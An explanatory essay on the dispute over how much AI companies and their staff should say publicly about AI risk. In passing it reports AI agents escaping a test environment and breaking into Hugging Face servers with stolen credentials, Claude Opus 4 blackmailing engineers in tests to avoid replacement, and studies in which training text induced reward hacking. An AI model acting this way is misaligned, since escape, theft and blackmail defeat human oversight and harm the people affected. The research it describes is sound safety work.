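# Public Speech and Internal Discipline on Risk in AI Companies

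## What is the dispute about speaking publicly on AI risk?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. There are only a few, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Their leaders disagree about how much people at these companies should say publicly about the dangers of what they build. Some executives write essays about losing control of AI and ask governments to pass laws. Others think a company should make its own product safe and stay out of the public debate. Employees also disagree with their employers and each other, and some have resigned over the issue.

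Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, names several dangers of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): loss of control over AI systems, the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had escaped from a test environment (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development. A safety incident is an event, like this one, in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits.

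### Two norms

Quiet engineering is the norm that a company works on safety internally, holds back unsafe products, and makes few public statements about danger. Meta, for example, delayed its AI agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in September 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Zuckerberg argued that companies already have a reason to get this right because people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask. Companies also face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), which puts the Muse delay at several months. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued similarly that a company should pause and fix a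 product it finds unsafe, and otherwise move as fast as it can.

Delaying a launch costs a company much more money than giving a speech about danger, so an outsider who wants to know which companies are serious about risk might do well to look at their launches first.

Public advocacy is public argument by a company or its staff about how dangerous AI is and what should be done. It rests on the norm that whoever sees a danger first has a duty to warn others early enough for them to act. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always put a substantial part of its effort into studying AI risks, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation, even when critics accused it of hype or of regulatory capture (getting governments to write rules that favour the company). A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), supports such advocacy by arguing that society can oversee the technology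 better when companies share detailed analyses of risk with the public.

The underlying disagreement is about whether one company can solve the problem alone. Zuckerberg says that every lab can take its own actions. Amodei thinks such actions are only part of what is needed. Anthropic can let outside checkers into its offices on its own, and has committed to doing so. But slowing the whole field requires agreement between rival companies, some of it legally difficult without government support, and then agreement between countries. A public campaign adds little if Zuckerberg is right that each company can do the work itself. On Amodei's view, a careless competitor could still cause a disaster even if one company quietly did everything well.

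No company follows either norm completely. Zuckerberg's post argued publicly against a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI has publicly supported mandatory national safety requirements, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). But ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that when the Associated Press asked about OpenAI's motives, a spokesperson said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", a view consistent with Zuckerberg's.

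Some critics of company warnings don't want the companies to stay quiet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and asks whether anyone should let the industry police itself, given that Anthropic is winning that race. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, argues that a company which truly believes its product might lead to widespread harm should stop at once and try to stop every other lab. He says a company without that belief should stop frightening people and explain what its tools are good for, which is the only part of his advice that resembles quiet engineering.

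### Who speaks, what they say and who hears it

People who argue about "speaking out" often have different acts in mind. It helps to ask who makes a statement, what it contains and who receives it.

The speaker may be the company, an executive, a current employee or a former one. Lawyers usually review an official statement first, and it may commit the company to something. An executive gets more attention, and often has a large personal stake in how the company does. Current employees have recent knowledge but can lose their jobs for sharing it. Former employees don't have that risk, but a contract may still bind them, and their knowledge goes out of date. Both current and former employees have departed from the company line. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the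 work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), said a departing colleague's warning was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, wanted different warnings rather than fewer. She told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was pushing aside dangers that exist today, such as military AI.

A public statement about AI risk may be an opinion or forecast, a policy demand, a fact about an incident, or a technical detail. Disclosure means releasing facts, such as an incident or a test result. It differs from giving an opinion, though one essay can do both. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a fact that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and wrote up in detail. Amodei's worry that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months is a forecast, which today's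 evidence cannot settle. A policy demand adds judgements about cost and politics, on which an engineer has no special authority. Technical detail, such as the exact steps an agent took to get out, can help people prevent the next escape or copy this one.

An employee may speak about risk to a manager, the board, a regulator, an outside evaluator, the press or the public. A report to a manager is easy to make, but it is also easy to suppress. A regulator can order a change if a law gives it the power. A post on social media reaches mostly people with no power over the company, and nobody can take it back.

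Some invented cases show how far these things come apart:

- A chief executive tells a television audience that AI has a one in ten chance of ending civilisation.
- A company discovers that an agent under test has logged in to a hospital's records system, and telephones the hospital and the regulator the next morning.
- An engineer, still employed, writes a newspaper column asking for a ban on training larger models. Everything in it is already public.
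- A researcher who has resigned sends a journalist the exact prompts that made a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus.
- A researcher shows an outside evaluator some test results that her manager would have preferred to keep in the building.

Someone might think the television forecast is useless, because viewers can't check it or do much about it, and still insist on the call to the hospital. A company that took this view would give few speeches and report incidents quickly. Another company could let its chief executive lecture on extinction every month and its staff publish any opinion they like, while its lawyers keep the hospital episode quiet until an internal review ends. The delay would have some justification, because early accounts of an incident are often wrong and may point attackers to a hole that is still open. Advocates of openness can also defend the newspaper column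 without defending the decision to give the journalist a copy of the virus prompts.

Washington has criticized Anthropic both for its commentary and for being slow to share information. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Senator Bernie Moreno had written to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about "panic-inducing commentary", while administration officials were angry that the company had been slow to tell them about safety incidents. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. A company could satisfy both complaints, since Moreno objected to commentary and the officials wanted facts.

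A person can also disagree with a statement and still think its author should be free to make it. In the LessWrong forum discussion *safety researchers should take public stance*, one commenter opposed a ban or pause on AI development but supported another researcher speaking his mind about it, and wanted OpenAI and other labs to have a culture in which employees feel free to do that.

### Contracts, reports and secrets

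A confidentiality agreement is a contract that forbids sharing a company's non-public information, which would normally include test results and incident logs. A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticizing the company, even without revealing any secrets. The difference matters most to former employees. Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement may write that the company is reckless, provided the evidence is already public, but the same article could breach a non-disparagement clause.

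A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Newspapers use the word more loosely. The headline of Martindale (2026), *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, applies it to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a public warning about where the whole field was heading. This is quite different from giving a document to a regulator. The difference can matter in law, because employers are forbidden to punish employees only for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies can depend on what it contains and who receives it, so an employee whose warning is correct may still be unprotected.

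Fear can also keep people from speaking when no rule forbids it, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Chan reported that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they feared a chilling effect at the company, while OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Such claims are hard to test because nobody records the objections that people decide not to raise.

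Much of the dispute is harder to settle because there are options between telling a manager and telling the press. One is to tell an outside evaluator, an independent organisation such as METR that tests a company's models or checks its safety practices. Amodei's plan would embed evaluators in each frontier company with access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Such a team can see things that the company has good reason not to publish. Some of these will be information hazards, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm, such as the virus prompts above.

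### Why AI is a harder case than most products

Newport compares the companies' warnings to a report from Ford saying that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison is partly fair, but anyone can buy a pickup and test it, whereas most of the evidence about frontier models (the training runs, the unreleased versions, the logs of what agents did) is held inside a few companies. The arrangements for embedded evaluators, who according to ABC News would have offices, access badges and company laptops, give some idea of how much outsiders cannot see. The builders themselves say that the product could be catastrophic. Amodei writes that a swarm as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. Experts disagree about the size of the risk.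 Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent at 10% or more. The survey is strong evidence that the worry extends beyond people with shares to sell. It is much weaker evidence about the true probability, because knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. Huang calls the worries "made up", and Newport, speaking as a computer scientist, says that companies can build very useful products on today's methods without any fear of moving towards disaster. Without warnings from insiders, outsiders have to guess at the risk, but they also have to decide how far to trust warnings from people who are selling the product.

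### Autumn 2026

The dispute began before 2026, but much happened that autumn. Over the summer, agents had broken out of test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon resigned on 8 September. Amodei published his essay the next weekend, and Zuckerberg replied on 15 September. On 9 October OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of the three researchers, and that evening Anthropic published its account of incidents involving government websites, which officials thought was late. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and the US midterm elections were weeks away, so investors and voters were also listening to the warnings, and reporters had begun to ask what the companies stood to gain from giving them.

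## What are the arguments for AI companies saying less about risk?

Senators, media scholars, security engineers and some AI safety researchers have reasons for wanting AI companies to say less about danger, but they usually object to different statements. A senator may dislike a chief executive's forecasts on television, while a security engineer worries about a technical appendix. An argument against the forecasts can fail to apply to the appendix.

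### The political argument

In an October article for the news site Axios, Curi reported that lawmakers, congressional staff and Washington insiders in both parties want AI executives to build their products safely and talk less, as the heads of other industries do. As Curi presents their case, AI needs rules and lawmakers have to agree on them, but constant talk of catastrophe and machine sentience turns an already complicated debate into "an impossible moral panic".

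The politicians she quotes by name are less united. Only Bernie Moreno, the Ohio Republican, objected to the warnings themselves. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, criticised executives' salesmanship, saying they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell the value of AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, thinks executives worry too little, and objected that some, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, want the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its data centres.

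In a letter to Dario Amodei on 5 October, Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to put their savings into the company, with a share offering on the way, while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the letter at length. Moreno cited Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He also cited Amodei's own figure of 25% for things going "really, really badly", and a CNN interview in which Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. He concluded that Amodei's instinct was "to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). He added that Americans do not learn from the commentary how the technology can defend them against the threats described.

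That last point is fair, but it is a reason for Amodei to add something to his warnings, not to drop them.

Events so far have both supported and undercut the claim that alarm makes rules harder to pass. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report, described growing numbers of lawmakers wanting new rules after two Anthropic researchers warned of extinction. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. In late November top Democrats demanded restrictions after Axios reported on alarm inside the companies, according to Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. But Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described President Trump as having "zero interest in hand-wringing about dystopian risks", and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei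 Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's latest proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic. An executive who wants a federal law will normally need a president's signature as well as Democratic votes, so he has some reason to take Moreno's advice about tone even if he thinks Moreno is wrong about the danger.

### Newport's dilemma

Moreno's question about investors is a version of an argument Newport made in June. He was provoked by *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report about AI coding agents that improve themselves beyond human control. He called this style of publicity "doom trolling" and, in an opinion piece for the New York Times, "morally indefensible". Newport argued that a company may not keep building its products while warning about them. If it believes they might lead to widespread harm, it has to stop building them, and if it doesn't believe this,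 it is exploiting the anxiety of millions of people to enrich a few stockholders.

Newport's argument is valid, but its premise about the duty to stop is weak. "Might" covers everything from one chance in a thousand to near certainty, and Newport needs the duty to hold across that whole range. He also needs stopping to reduce the risk. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it stays in the race. Leaving would slow the race a little, lowering the risk by one percentage point, but it would also end the company's safety research and its influence on the law, raising the risk by three. The total would then be 22%. A company with those beliefs could be sincere both in warning about the risk and in continuing its work.

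But every lab can produce its own numbers like these. Outsiders can't check them, and each lab has a great deal of money at stake in the answer. Newport mocks this excuse with the Ford comparison.

A better third option is for a company to promise to stop at a specified point. Senator Sanders's *AI Pause Letter* to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg lists some promises of this kind that the companies had already made. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop development if a frontier model reached a "critical risk threshold" and the company could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI said the same year that it would halt further development at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. A company can keep such a promise while it builds AI and warns about the risks, provided that it does stop at that point. One problem is that the companies also judge when they have reached it.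 Sanders thinks they already have and tells them to "stand by your words", but the companies plainly disagree. Amodei's September call to pace development is another option, since it asks everyone to slow down together. Some lawmakers thought it too mild and wanted liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026).

Even if Newport is right about all of this, his argument supports silence less than it first appears to. A company that expects disaster and builds anyway does wrong by building, and if it also stopped warning people, they would face the same danger with less notice. A reader made this point under Newport's post, citing fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew that their business posed grave risks and went to great lengths to conceal them. Another reader replied that AI companies do the opposite, presumably for the same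 reason, which is to attract investment.

### Warnings as advertising

Michael Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, developed that suspicion into an argument. He says that AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, which investors will only supply for the most powerful technology in history, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end the human race. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) concludes that warnings of extinction help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, and his argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", which could be true even if the companies profit from it.

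Politicians tend to put it more crudely. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans in Congress were dismissing the warnings as a money grab. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could really want a slowdown because of how fast they spend money. These two theories don't fit together very well, because warnings help a company raise money to go faster in the first and give it a respectable excuse to spend less in the second. Either might be true of a particular statement, but a theory of motive that explains both speeding up and slowing down predicts very little.

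Serazio's own research also gives some reason to doubt that fear sells AI subscriptions. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If fear sold subscriptions, one would expect the commercials to use it. Talk of danger may work better on investors, although Moreno thought it a very strange thing to tell them.

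Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, distrusts the speakers at least as much as Serazio does but draws a different conclusion. "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). But she thinks the technology is dangerous and that Congress should regulate it strictly, on the advice of independent experts, civil society and the communities AI affects most.

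Bayes' rule shows why her position is coherent. The odds of danger after a warning equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of how likely the warning would be if the danger were real to how likely it would be if the danger were not. If companies would issue the same warnings either way, that ratio is 1, and someone who started at 10% stays at 10%. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety. The person at 10% has to look for evidence elsewhere, in incidents, test results and the views of people with no commercial interest. A company that wants to be believed should publish more that outsiders can verify.

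### Who should be making forecasts?

Another objection is that nobody can build up a record of well-calibrated forecasts about human extinction, meaning one in which things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. AI company staff also have money, careers and friendships tied up in the subject, yet audiences treat an insider's figure as a measurement. On this view, staff should leave predictions of catastrophe to independent scientists.

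Members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the United Nations, came close to arguing for saying less about risk at an event in New York on 21 September. Reporters asked about Coxon's claim that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral answered that scientists should work out what they do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to the AFP report in New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, complained that people treat AI risk either as killer robots or as nothing much, when the truth is more complicated.

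Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI and a co-chair of the panel, agreed with them only in part. He separated what scientists know about the risks from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. He disliked shouting because "someone else can also shout very loudly", but he asked for a worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and "the severity of the risks". Unlike Barral, who wanted less fear, Bengio wanted people to talk carefully about the worst outcomes. A company could follow his advice and still publish a long essay on losing control of AI, as long as it separated observation from guesswork. The panel itself has warned that people could exploit AI for cyberattacks and biological threats, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*.

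It is also hard to find the neutral scientists to whom company staff are supposed to defer. Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses. People who play down the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, told CBS that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 and that scaring people was irresponsible, according to 陈 (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, an article in China's *Global Times*. His 0% is also a forecast, and a bolder one than Hubinger's 10%.

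The objection therefore applies to confident numerical forecasts, high or low, from anyone with a stake. It applies much less to an employee who describes what a model did in a test, because that doesn't require forecasting skill.

### Security

An attacker can use a precise description of a weakness, and a rival can use a precise description of how a company achieved something. Nobody can take back either description once it is published, so companies should keep some information private.

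Few people would dispute this about the virus prompts from the earlier example. But the premises only cover information that helps someone do something. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at one in five gives a hacker nothing to use, and neither does an engineer who asks for a law. Some cases are borderline. If someone remarks that a new model has alarmed the company's own security team, rivals learn that such a model is possible and thieves learn what to look for. That might justify rewording the remark or delaying it for a few weeks, but it hardly justifies a rule against discussing cyber risk.

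Researchers already make these judgements one finding at a time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) concerns a method that trains a model to give answers that agree with each other. The method can strengthen bad tendencies that a model already has, so an adversary could use it for that purpose. The paper rates this danger as modest, because the adversary would first have to train the bad tendencies into the model, and it argues that defenders gain more from knowing what to check. It adds that frontier companies have probably seen the effect in their own tests. In that case secrecy would mainly have kept the finding from independent researchers. (People who want to publish something aren't neutral judges of whether it is safe to publish, of course.)

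A company could separate policy from sensitive detail when it writes about its own models, as governments routinely do. In August 2026, a group of US senators asked the administration to clarify its policy on access to AI models. They requested an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary" (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026).

### Talk that ends up in training data

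The last argument applies only to AI. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the models pick up patterns from it about how AI systems behave. Future models will train on public warnings about AI systems that deceive people and seize power, which may make the models more likely to do the same. *consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore suggests keeping threat models (accounts of how an AI system might do harm) private.

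The post relies on a January 2025 experiment reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and other alignment researchers at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by violating its intent, for instance by rewriting the test that checks your code. The researchers had a model generate two sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often hacks rewards and the other a world in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. They then trained existing models further on one set or the other. The largest model hacked rewards 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after the first set and 3.5% after the second. One of the five models showed no rise.

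Realistic post-training removed most of the damage. Attempts to overwrite tests, already rare, fell to around zero, and more ordinary kinds of reward hacking rose only slightly. The team called the work preliminary and named the large volume of text as a key limitation. The "often hacks" set alone had about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained models from scratch. Their four models each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and differed only in their training text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One of these got documents in which AI systems behaved badly when the stakes were high, and the other got documents in which they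 behaved well. The researchers gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown. They wrote synthetic documents for only some of the scenarios, so that they could test whether any effect spread to the rest.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
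|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for keeping quiet, since removing text about AI made the models behave better. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including science fiction, and flagged over 9% of the pretraining text. A company could not remove that much by having its chief executive stop publishing essays. The third row is closer to what extra warnings would do, and it shows a small effect that did not spread to the held-back scenarios. After post-training, the model trained on the additional bad stories chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text, though bad stories added late in training caused a lasting increase in such actions.

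The amount of text matters too. One per cent of the pretraining text was about five billion tokens, equivalent to nearly 400,000 essays of 10,000 words, at perhaps 13,000 tokens each. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a much smaller amount could have an effect, and they tested models far weaker than the ones companies sell.

Commercial models show signs of the same thing. In tests with a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being replaced. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic later traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil, and that its researchers thought science fiction was the most likely source. There is also some evidence for the worry about published threat models. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*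 (2025) quotes an Anthropic paper whose researchers saw signs that earlier alignment papers had influenced a model's behaviour in some tests.

Anthropic's remedy was to add training documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories of AI systems behaving admirably. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reports that some earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of tests, and that none since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so. This agrees with the last row of the table, where good stories had a far larger effect than filtering. Many of those stories describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so the training text still describes the danger.

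*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers* gives the bluntest reply. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argue that an AI plan is bad if it works only when nobody on the internet criticises it, because somebody always will. They add that an AI clever enough to be dangerous could work out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve anything once switched off, and that a world that had agreed not to mention the problem would be badly placed to deal with it. Their argument from cleverness is about future systems and doesn't show that today's models are immune to such talk, and the experiments suggest they aren't. But developers choose what goes into the training data, and they can filter it or add to it without asking the public to keep quiet.

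Some technical writing may still deserve care for this reason. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how companies monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. They suggest filtering such material out of the training data, which a company can do for its own models but not for a rival's.

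## What are the arguments for speaking openly?

The case for openness starts with the fact that AI companies hold the evidence about the risks. Lawmakers can't write sensible rules about a danger nobody has described to them, insurers can't price it, and the people it would harm can't accept or refuse the risk. When CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* appeared in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies were largely left to police themselves. Outsiders learned mostly what a company chose to tell them.

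### Why competition doesn't reveal the danger

In theory, competition could lead companies to disclose their risks through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose three companies sell similar models, with a 1%, 5% and 10% chance of causing a serious accident this year. If none of them discloses its risk, buyers assume the average for each, about 5.3%, so the safest company gains by publishing its test results. Buyers then assume 7.5% for the other two, so the 5% company publishes as well, and buyers can guess that the last company has the highest risk.

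Unravelling works only under conditions that mostly don't hold in AI. Buyers must be able to check the results, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would escape control. They must also care about the harm, much of which would fall on other people. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no customer had bought them. Finally, a company must know its own risk, which requires testing, and the companies that test hardest find the most embarrassing results. A company that never ran tests like the ones in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail would have had fewer bad results on record than Anthropic.

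Competitors can expose some of the risks in each other's models. Anthropic ran the blackmail test on other companies' models and, CBS News reported, found that almost all of the popular ones also resorted to blackmail. But a company can test only the rival models it can access, which excludes most unreleased ones.

These arguments seem to support disclosure much more than public advocacy, at least where facts are concerned. A regulator with a legal right to see test results would learn more than any newspaper reader, without alarming anyone. But somebody has to persuade a legislature to create that regulator, and legislators want to know what insiders believe as well as what they have measured.

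### Warnings that cost something

If a warning is weak evidence when the speaker earns money from it, it should be better evidence when the speaker loses money or a job over it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference.

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI companies, 20 are unsafe. Among both the safe and the unsafe companies, 60% give speeches saying that AI could be dangerous. Far fewer withdraw a profitable model and explain why (40% of the unsafe companies and 5% of the safe ones).

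| Warning | Unsafe companies issuing it (of 20) | Safe companies issuing it (of 80) | Chance that a company issuing it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech about danger | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| Costly withdrawal | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Withdrawal that also attracts investors | 8 | 16 | 33% |

A listener learns nothing from the speech, because the chance that the company is unsafe is 20% both before and after it. A withdrawal is eight times as likely from an unsafe company as from a safe one, so it raises that chance to about 67%. If safe companies learn that withdrawing a model makes them look responsible and their technology look powerful, more of them will do it. If 20% of them do, as in the last row, a withdrawal is only twice as likely from an unsafe company, and the chance falls to 33%. The suspicion that withdrawals are marketing therefore weakens the inference, but the inference fails completely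 only if safe companies withdraw models as often as unsafe ones do.

None of this is a reason to punish companies for speaking. If punishment deterred three-quarters of the companies that would have given a warning against their own interests, two unsafe companies and one safe one would still give it. Each warning would be as convincing as before, but 18 of the 20 unsafe companies would stay silent instead of 12.

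Real warnings are hard to place in the table. When Anthropic reported that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2025). Rogelberg also reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. The donation was small relative to the company's $380 billion valuation, at about 0.005%. A reputation for caution can also bring in revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business.

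The warnings about jobs seem harder to explain as a way to attract investors. Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that by August, as their companies headed for share offerings, he and Sam Altman had both softened their messages. If alarm attracted investors, they would have had a reason to keep raising it. The timing doesn't prove why they changed their messages, but it suggests that the job warnings were hurting their companies and so deserved more weight than the reassurance that followed.

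Employees who resign give up a larger share of what they have. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon wrote in September that the industry understands the risks and is going ahead anyway, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Giving up a job is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can be wrong. People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for safety jobs, so even a safe company would probably see some alarmed resignations. A similar warning would be stronger evidence if it came from an engineer hired to make models more capable, or if it named a failed test that outsiders could follow up. Sharma's letter described pressure "to set aside what matters most", which is hard to check.

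A company that shut itself down might give a warning that nobody could dismiss. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that one do this and announce that it doesn't want to be responsible for building the thing that kills everyone. One commenter thought many people would say the company was making excuses because it couldn't win the race. Another imagined a rival chief executive telling investors the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that his own company had a new safety technique. Both objections are plausible, though it would be hard to dismiss giving up hundreds of billions of dollars as a sales pitch. Other commenters suggested that a company could stop training more powerful models and keep selling the ones it has, which would cost less but also be less convincing.

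### Staff as public voices

Some people at AI companies took their jobs to make AI safer, and privately wish that nobody were building it. Ishual (the pen name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński (2025) argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a LessWrong post of 19 September, that these people should say so publicly. They wanted staff to support a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. They also wanted staff with influence to press their employer to let colleagues speak without retaliation, and to say publicly if they fail. They thought everyone else in the AI safety community should praise those who join a company and speak out, and be "deeply skeptical" of those who join and stay silent.

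Advocates of speaking openly argue mainly that people won't coordinate unless they know that others would too. They illustrate this with the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Say that a share of the stag is worth 3, a rabbit is worth 1, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who thinks the other will join with probability *p* expects 3*p* from the stag, so he should try for it if *p* is above one third. Two hunters who both want the stag may still settle for rabbits if neither has told the other. Public statements by lab staff would raise *p*.

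The AI race may not have these payoffs, however. If a company would rather keep racing even when it is certain that all the others will stop, raising *p* achieves nothing and only enforcement will help. Ishual and Bagiński also say that the personal sacrifice involved in speaking makes a statement credible, but they want staff to keep that sacrifice small and the community to reward those who speak. The more this succeeds, the less credible each statement becomes. One commenter predicted that such a norm would lead to peer pressure to make extreme statements.

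Several lab employees responded by stating their views. One, who works on capabilities at Anthropic, called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said he would probably prefer to slow development by a factor of five to ten. He wrote that he regularly said such things inside the company without much social penalty, though he wouldn't expect the same at other labs.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined. He thinks a ban is politically unrealistic, and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce his influence. He was less afraid of dismissal than of senior managers coming to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers". In the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, he also described how he thinks large companies in general handle the media:

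- Employees may talk to journalists or go on podcasts if the company trusts them not to produce an alarming headline.
- Communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast.
- Someone who causes trouble probably loses permission to do interviews. Continuing after being told to stop could get them fired.
- Appearing in the media without permission is much more serious than posting something provocative on social media.

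He added that jargon helps because "self exfiltration" makes a less catchy headline than "escape the data center". He advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind, and regretted that people might draw wrong conclusions from his own recent podcast interview.

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind described "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly. In hindsight, he often saw nothing concrete worth fearing. At one point he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, but he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him.

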